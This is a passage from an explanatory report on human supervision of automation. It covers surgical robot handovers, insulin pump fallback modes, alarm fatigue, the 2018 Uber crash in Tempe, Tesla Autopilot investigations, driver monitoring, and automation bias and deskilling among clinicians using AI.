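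A more recent experiment came closer to real surgery, though still in animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, had a robot remove the appendix from live rabbits by electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting state against the training recordings and handed over control, which she could take back at any time. The robot finished three of four operations, each in 15 to 34 seconds of automatic control. In the fourth, one arm started with its joints in an awkward configuration. A safety program stopped the arm before it touched the tissue, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand.

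The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached. A program was supposed to recognise the stage from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon at only about a quarter of the steps. A robot that relies on such a program can't reliably report how far it has got, which is one of the first things a person taking over would ask.

According to *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), workshop participants expected surgery on soft tissue with changing complications to remain human-led "for the foreseeable future". Chest surgery may remain so for even longer because the great vessels are so close, as *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* points out. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* recommends camera control as a natural place to start. If the camera robot fails,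 the surgeon loses a good view but can keep her instruments still until she gets it back.

### What a surgeon must know to resume

If SRT-H stops after putting two clips on the cystic duct, the surgeon needs to know that the third clip is missing, because cutting the duct then could let bile leak into the abdomen. Tissue or blood can hide the clips in the video, so the system should also display a list of completed steps that she can check against the video.

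The surgeon needs to know where every instrument is, including any outside the camera's view. Her hand controls may also be in a different position from the robot's arms, a problem engineers met with the undersea arm in the 1970s. If control passed to her immediately, an instrument could jump to match her hands, so the robot should hold still until the two positions are aligned.

Tension is harder to show. A gripper pulling on the gallbladder looks much like one only holding it, and many surgical robots give the surgeon little or no sense of touch. Stretched tissue springs back if she lets go and may tear if she pulls further. A force reading on the screen would help if the instrument can measure force accurately.

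Knowing why the robot has requested a handover helps the surgeon decide where to look first. In the fourth rabbit, the problem was in the robot's arm, and the tissue was unharmed. If a robot stops because it has lost sight of an artery, the surgeon may have to control bleeding first. If the alarm gives only the message "manual control required", she has to identify the problem herself while the time budget runs down.

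Control can also pass gradually. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a method, used with STAR, that blends the surgeon's commands with the robot's according to the robot's confidence level. This avoids a sudden switch, but as with a car that gradually reduces its steering assistance, the surgeon may be unsure how much of a movement she is controlling.

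### From a glucose reading to a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin pump replaces it in a loop that repeats about every five minutes:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags a few minutes behind the blood.
2. A transmitter sends the reading to the pump or a controller, which checks that it is recent and plausible.
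3. A program compares the reading or a forecast with a target and calculates how much insulin would close the gap.
4. It subtracts the insulin that is still active from earlier doses.
5. It applies limits on how much the pump may deliver.
6. A motor pushes the dose through a thin tube under the skin.

Suppose the reading is 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. Reaching the target takes 80/50, or 1.6 units. If 1.1 units from earlier doses are still active, the person needs only 0.5 more. Commercial pumps use more elaborate formulas, but they all have to allow for active insulin, or they would treat the same high reading again every five minutes.

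Most of these insulin pumps are hybrid systems, which rely on the wearer to announce meals and to take over when the automation stops. If a wearer takes over at 200 mg/dL and gives herself the full 1.6 units to reach her target of 120, insulin still active from earlier doses could lower her glucose to 65, low enough to make her shaky and confused. She can't feel how much insulin is still active, so that amount is the most important information in this handover.

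### How the MiniMed 670G left automatic mode

The FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system, in 2016. When the pump lost its sensor data, it switched to a fixed background rate, based on the wearer's recent insulin use, for up to 90 minutes. If the data had not returned by then, it went to manual mode and used the background rates that the wearer and her doctor had programmed.

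Dosing limits could also end automatic control. After about four hours at its maximum rate, or two and a half hours at its minimum, the pump prompted the wearer to do a fingertip blood test. A long period at the maximum could mean that the tube was blocked or that the sensor was reading too high, in which case more insulin would be dangerous. The check was sensible, but the prompt could come at night, and the pump left automatic mode if the wearer slept through it.

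In the trial that supported approval, automatic mode was on for a median of about 87% of the time. Ordinary users had it on less. Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults at an American clinic, who had automatic mode on for about 66% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth. About 30% of them gave it up within six months. In a one-year study at Stanford, Lal and colleagues (2019) found that trouble with the sensor was the main reason for giving up. The figures for time in automatic mode do not show how many exits people had. Ten short exits can take up as much time as one long exit, but would be a much greater nuisance.

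Later systems removed many of the demands on the wearer. Tandem's Control-IQ could give correction doses by itself and used a sensor that needed no routine fingertip calibration. When readings stopped for about 20 minutes, the system returned to the programmed background rates, then resumed automatic control once readings came back. In a six-month trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, users had automatic control on for a median of 90% of the time. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G also added automatic corrections and allowed longer periods at the dosing limits.

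These trials involved different people from those in the clinic study, so the gap between 51% and 90% overstates the effect of the design. Still, the changes address the complaints of people who had given up. But if the pump returns to preset rates silently, a wearer who doesn't notice may expect it to correct a high reading when it no longer can.

### Alarm fatigue

An alarm is the usual way to call a person back, but people become less responsive to alarms the more often they sound unnecessarily. Researchers call this alarm fatigue.

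Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a Californian hospital for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two beds would hear one about every four minutes. They also checked more than 12,000 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89% were false.

Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to alarms. Only about one alarm in 200 required action, and the typical response took about ten minutes. Responses slowed by about 15% with each hour of a shift. Nurses reacted faster to alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms, so some of the delay was sound judgement about which alarms could wait. But if an insulin pump or anaesthetic machine needs help within two minutes, its designers can't assume that a nurse will recognise its alarm as urgent.

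Reducing false alarms is better than making alarms louder. Monitors can delay an alarm by a few seconds, since many brief dips in oxygen readings correct themselves, or doctors can set alarm limits to suit the patient. Either change can hide a real emergency or delay the response to it.

### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

In September 2023 the FDA issued guidance on physiological closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. One example is an anaesthetic pump that responds to a patient's brain activity. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, so manufacturers may use other methods that meet the law. The FDA has separate requirements for automated insulin systems.

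The agency asks makers to plan fallback modes for when closed-loop control can't continue, such as when a sensor comes loose. It does not prescribe one mode for all devices. The maker has to define what triggers the fallback and what the device then delivers, and justify the choice based on the risks to the patient. The device must also make the change clear to the user.

Human-factors testing checks whether people can manage the handover. For an anaesthetic pump, testers could disconnect the brain sensor during a simulated operation while the anaesthetist is busy with another task, and observe whether she notices, identifies the current dose and sets a safe one by hand. If she expected the failure, the test would be a poor guide to how she would respond in a real operation, just as tests of alert volunteers in a driving simulator are a poor guide to how commuters respond.

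### Choosing a fallback

Designers have four basic options, and each leaves a different hazard.

| Fallback | Suits | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Cases where too much treatment is the main danger | The untreated condition gets worse |
| Hold the last dose | Short gaps in the data of a stable patient | The dose may suit a condition that has passed |
| Return to a preset dose | Longer gaps | The patient's needs may differ from the usual |
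| Call a clinician | Problems that need judgement | Nobody may come in time |

Suppose a pump wearer normally needs one unit of insulin an hour, and the pump has doubled that rate because her glucose is rising after a meal. The sensor then fails for two hours. If the pump stops, she misses two units, and her glucose will eventually be about 100 mg/dL higher than it would have been at her normal rate. If the pump holds the doubled rate after the rise is over, she gets two units too many and ends up about 100 mg/dL lower, which would be a medical emergency if she started at 150. If the pump returns to its preset rate of one unit an hour, she gets the right amount if her needs are back to normal, but one unit too many if she has gone for a run and needs only half a unit an hour.

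Holding the last dose is therefore reasonable for a missed reading or two, and the preset dose is safer after that. As a further precaution, when Insulet's Omnipod 5 has no sensor data, it compares its own recent background rate with the programmed one and delivers the lower. This leaves some risk of high glucose, which usually takes hours to do harm, but reduces the risk of low glucose, which can make a person unconscious much sooner. With a noradrenaline pump, by contrast, a low dose can kill within minutes, so holding the last dose while an alarm sounds is usually the better choice. However, if the sensor had been reading too low before it failed, the dose being held is already too high.

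Calling a clinician has to accompany one of the other options, because the device must do something until she arrives.

A surgical robot's nearest equivalent to holding a dose is keeping its instruments in place. This can be right for a clamp closing a vessel, but a rigid arm that grips tissue while the patient breathes can tear it. Opening the gripper could restart the bleeding. No preset position is safe at every stage of an operation, so the robot needs a different fallback for each task and a surgeon close enough to finish by hand.

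## Inattention in people who supervise automation

Unlike a driver or surgeon who takes over after an alarm, a supervisor may have to notice on their own that something is wrong, after the machine has worked properly for hours.

### Why monitoring is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this difficulty in industrial plants and on flight decks. Engineers automate a job because a computer does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, the operator can't follow each decision as it happens. She can judge only whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the engineers thought too weak for the job.

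Attention also declines with time. Bainbridge wrote that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She relied on work by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that. They still caught most of the jumps, so "impossible" is too strong for this result, but it is fair if the job allows no misses at all, as driving nearly does. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible even in theory, because it conflicts with basic features of the human mind.

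Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults, which leaves open who notices when the alarm fails. She also warned that a good controller can hide a growing fault. For example, a car that keeps correcting its steering for a slow puncture may feel normal until it can no longer compensate. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

### When other tasks compete

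Most people who supervise automation also have other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains complacency as a shift of attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people attend to the manual tasks and check the automated one less often. A long run without failures encourages them to check even less.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) showed the effect in an experiment with 24 adults, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the program missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions.

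For half of the participants, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 malfunctions per block for some and nine for the others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels. People in the alternating group soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the program missed, while people in the constant group caught about a third.

The programs caught 72% of malfunctions on average in both groups. Including the malfunctions that people caught, the total was about 95% with alternating reliability and 81% with constant reliability. Since the programs performed equally well, the difference came from how people watched them.

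People with the more reliable constant program did no worse than those with the less reliable one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that automation with constant reliability is hard to monitor, but not the common claim that attention falls as reliability rises. The constant groups were small, and even the more reliable program failed twice every ten minutes. A car may go for weeks without a serious failure, which is far outside the range tested.

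In the journal version, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well under both conditions. This result fits the idea of competing tasks better than the idea that people tire of watching.

### A fault or a sensible choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several tasks has to divide her attention, and she will miss some failures even if she divides it as well as possible. On this view, an investigator should first work out how often she should have checked, and call her complacent only if she checked less often than that.

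*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this test to earlier data from a similar flight simulation. In the model, the best checking strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty than necessary, which suggests that at least some of their inattention was a real error. The test's result depends on the penalties the modeller assigns to each task, and few workplaces have written these down.

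A moment of inattention can seem a reasonable risk to the operator, but it can also endanger others, such as pedestrians, who have not agreed to it. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once in 1,000 hours on average, and she looks at her phone for five seconds. The chance that a problem begins during that glance is about one in 720,000. If she takes 10,000 such glances a year, the chance that a problem begins during one of them is about 1.4%. Among 100,000 drivers like her, about 1,400 problems a year would begin while the driver was looking away.

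### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

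| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
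| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
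| 0.02 | Switches off as she takes over | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Every time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators said they regularly encountered them.

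Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second the operator was supposed to recognise the danger and take over, but the system did not warn her that it had detected an emergency. After the second ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently.

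Hard braking could still have made a large difference. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph. This estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up force, so the speed would have been higher.

An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was clearly visible under the streetlights. NTSB investigators calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

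The operator had looked down for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes (34%) that the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no input from her. Her lawyers later said that the show was only playing in the background while she read work messages on another phone.

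The board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". However, the show started before the car reached a public road, so a gradual loss of vigilance can't explain it. Her familiarity with the route is a more likely influence. She had completed it 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it drove. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations with the factory system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walking path and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might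 have done worse.

Uber had also removed a second employee from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, this employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this job to the driver, who could do it on a simpler tablet, and used the change to put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people in each car.

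The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague in the car to object if she watched a television show. Uber had a camera facing her, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, checks found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, but left this common problem to occasional checks. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

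Uber gave technical reasons for some of these choices, and each may have looked tolerable by itself. Together, they left the operator as the main protection against errors that Uber expected its unfinished software to make.

### Long-term supervision on public roads

Ordinary Tesla owners do a similar job to Uber's trained operator when they use Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In 2021 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Alberto Morando compared where Tesla drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off. With it on, 22% of their glances down or at the centre screen lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% with it off.

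NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those, for at least ten. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that people could use so freely.

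These data cover only crashes, so they leave out every occasion when a driver intervened in time. They can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous per mile. But a crash into a hazard that was in view for ten seconds is strong evidence that the driver was not supervising.

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023. The recall's software update added more prominent warnings and further checks, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, because updated cars had crashed and owners could opt out of part of it.

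In January 2025, after fatal collisions with stationary vehicles, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitors their eyes. In October 2025 it began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with the more capable Full Self-Driving system, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. A supervisor may have very little time to stop such an error, since a car waiting at a red light can move into the junction within a second or two.

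A system's name can also affect how people supervise it. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading, and gave the company time to change its marketing before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the term in California in early 2026.

### Gaze monitoring, warnings and lockouts

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The time limit matters a great deal. In the crash, the operator last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up five seconds later. With a five-second limit, the chime would have sounded just as she looked up. A three-second limit would have warned her three seconds before impact, which left one second to understand the scene and brake fully.

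In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven of these glances lasted three seconds or more. A system that added up her time looking away would have detected the problem well before Herzberg stepped into the road, and could have acted then.

UN Regulation No. 171, the rule for driver assistance, combines several of these measures. The car must check whether the driver is physically engaged, for example with her hands on the wheel, and use her eye or head position to check whether she is looking at the driving task. If she is disengaged, the car must warn her, then strengthen the warning, and finally stop if she still doesn't respond. If she remains disengaged for long periods, the car must disable the system until she restarts the car.

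Warnings change drivers' behaviour, but not always as designers want. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave 14 people a Tesla to drive for about a month each. They set off 3,858 attention warnings. As they got used to the system, the number of warnings that escalated fell by nearly two-thirds. The drivers had learned to respond sooner, but some had also learned how little they had to do before returning to another activity. Doing the minimum is harder to get away with if a lockout depends on cumulative inattention rather than on each unanswered warning.

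A driver can also watch the road without expecting to act. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track until it failed to avoid an object. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 (28%) still hit the object. Many had seen it and assumed the car would deal with it. This is the best evidence against relying on gaze monitoring alone, because these drivers would have passed almost any camera check.

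### Shorter shifts, second operators and planted tests

Mackworth found that people kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. After the crash, Uber replaced its ten-hour limit with a far looser schedule than Mackworth's, allowing four hours in the driver's seat per shift with a break after two. Neither of Uber's limits would have affected the Tempe operator, who had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Shorter spells help with fatigue and fading vigilance, but they do little to prevent distraction when an operator starts a television show before driving.

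Uber also brought back the second operator, a change NTSB investigators welcomed. But Uber restarted testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so we can't tell from its later record how much the extra person helped. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation missed about as many events as people working alone when the automation failed to report them. A colleague in the next seat would probably still deter an operator from openly using a phone, though the experiment didn't test this.

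People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planted test events make them more common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for targets in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports plant test events by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners used to finding weapons and shows managers who is missing them.

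A car company can't put a real pedestrian in the road to test whether a driver is paying attention. It could simulate failures of the car's automation, but Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failures were artificially increased. A harmless request, such as pressing a button when a symbol appears, avoids this problem, but drivers may be able to respond without paying attention to the road. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can similarly write down numbers without noticing what they are.

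Temporarily returning the task to the person is more promising. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people take over the gauge-watching task for ten minutes partway through a session, and those people detected more of the program's failures afterwards. A test driver could similarly drive part of each route by hand, though this would mean fewer automated miles.

### Who takes the blame

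The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

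The legal outcome in Tempe partly fits this pattern. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's relatives. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide and in July 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence. She received three years' supervised probation. The safety board had named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

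But Vasquez had control over the outcome. She could have braked at any moment, Uber had trained her to do it, and the company's rules banned phone use. Elish's argument applies better to what Vasquez couldn't control, including the disabled Volvo brakes, the silent one-second delay and the empty seat beside her. She was rightly held responsible for looking away, but she was the only person held criminally responsible for a crash that several company decisions had made more likely.

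A civil jury in Miami divided the blame differently in August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash.

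The jurors found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. They set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict counts against the strongest form of Elish's argument, because jurors blamed the driver most but still made the company pay heavily for how it designed and promoted the system. But one case doesn't establish a pattern. In 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. That same year, a driver was sentenced to probation for manslaughter after a Tesla crash with Autopilot on killed two people near Los Angeles.

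The Tempe case was also criminal, while the Miami case was civil. Prosecutors usually need to show that a particular person behaved criminally, which is easier with a driver recorded on video than with a design decision made by many people at a company. A civil jury can divide fault among several parties by percentage. Whether the nearest human takes all the blame may depend on whether the case reaches a civil jury, which companies can often prevent by settling.

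## Clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice and loss of skill

A radiologist who reads mammograms with an AI program may accept a wrong suggestion, which is an example of automation bias. After months of reading this way, she may also become worse at reading scans without the program, which researchers call deskilling. Either can happen without the other. A clinician who follows a wrong suggestion may be looking directly at the evidence against it, unlike a safety driver who has stopped watching the road.

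### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

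| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the scans for which the system's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Their errors weren't simply careless, because people with little confidence in their own reading have reason to defer to a system that seems accurate.

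The table probably overstates what wrong advice would do in a clinic. It compares scans that had right suggestions with scans that had wrong ones, and without a comparison to unaided readings, some of the errors might have happened anyway. Only the exact category counted as correct, although some neighbouring categories lead to the same care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, avoids this scoring problem by grouping the two lowest categories together and the two highest together. In the table's study, the suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the 40 scans, a rate that few hospitals would tolerate. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but a radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in 100 scans might be less ready for it.

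*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) has a better comparison, because nine readers checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that expertise can sometimes fully protect readers from being misled by the AI. A marked spot may be easier to check than a suggested category, since an expert can compare the spot with familiar anatomy.

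### Flawed advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make mistakes harder to notice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

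Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The doctors could ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger still.

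Every doctor in the trial was offered AI advice, so the trial did not test whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Less experienced doctors can also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers removed much of the less experienced physicians' gain.

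### Whether a pair beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The difference across 370 comparisons was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Hospitals that add AI advice usually hope for a better result, with the doctor and the program correcting each other's mistakes. The pairs did better than people alone, so the result doesn't mean that AI made people worse.

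The average combines very different situations. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people alone were better than the AI, while adding a person tended to worsen it when the AI alone was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who perform a task poorly are also poor at supervising it.

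A simple inequality shows what matters in a particular design. Suppose the program is right in a share p of cases. The person corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. Giving the person the final decision improves accuracy only if

r × (1 − p) > d × p

In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 45.5% of the scans on which the program's suggestion was wrong, and the wrong rating for 17.7% of those on which it was right. At these rates, their review would reduce errors only if the program were right less than about 72% of the time, compared with about 49% for the inexperienced radiologists. If the program were right 95% of the time, the very experienced group would correct about two errors in every 100 scans and introduce about 17.

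Those limits apply to one artificial experiment that counted every wrong category as a mistake. In a real clinic the two kinds of mistake would also differ in seriousness, since changing "normal" to "benign" does no harm and catching a missed cancer may save a life. But a hospital could measure p, r and d for its own staff and software, and those numbers would be more useful to it than the average of 106 experiments. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they predate most of the language models that doctors now use, and many had nothing to do with medicine.

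### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI programs can mark suspected growths on the screen, and in randomised trials they raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

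Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

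Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but they show that any growths doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

The patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients were healthier in ways that the records don't show, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. A heavier workload could also have made doctors hurry, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

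The results on days with AI make a change in the mix of patients a more plausible explanation. With the program on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they had found without help before. An earlier randomised trial found that this program raised detection by a relative 20% or so. If it did the same here, the expected rate without AI would be about 21%, close to the actual 22.4%. A change in patients could explain the whole pattern without any loss of skill.

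However, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the control groups had already become worse at working without it. If that is right, the 20% figure is too high and the calculation above fails. Only a comparison with similar centres that never adopted AI, or a trial that randomises doctors to it, could distinguish between the explanations.

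Chance probably exaggerated some of the differences between centres. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their rates in those first three months were high by chance. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about concluding that AI alone caused the falls.

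Even a real fall might reflect less effort rather than less ability. Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of practice to lose a skill, but it is long enough to get used to waiting for a marker on the screen. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, people moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths. A doctor with this habit might recover quickly once she noticed it, without the retraining that a lost skill would require.

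In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. This shift could be worthwhile while the program works, but the Polish data don't show whether it happened.

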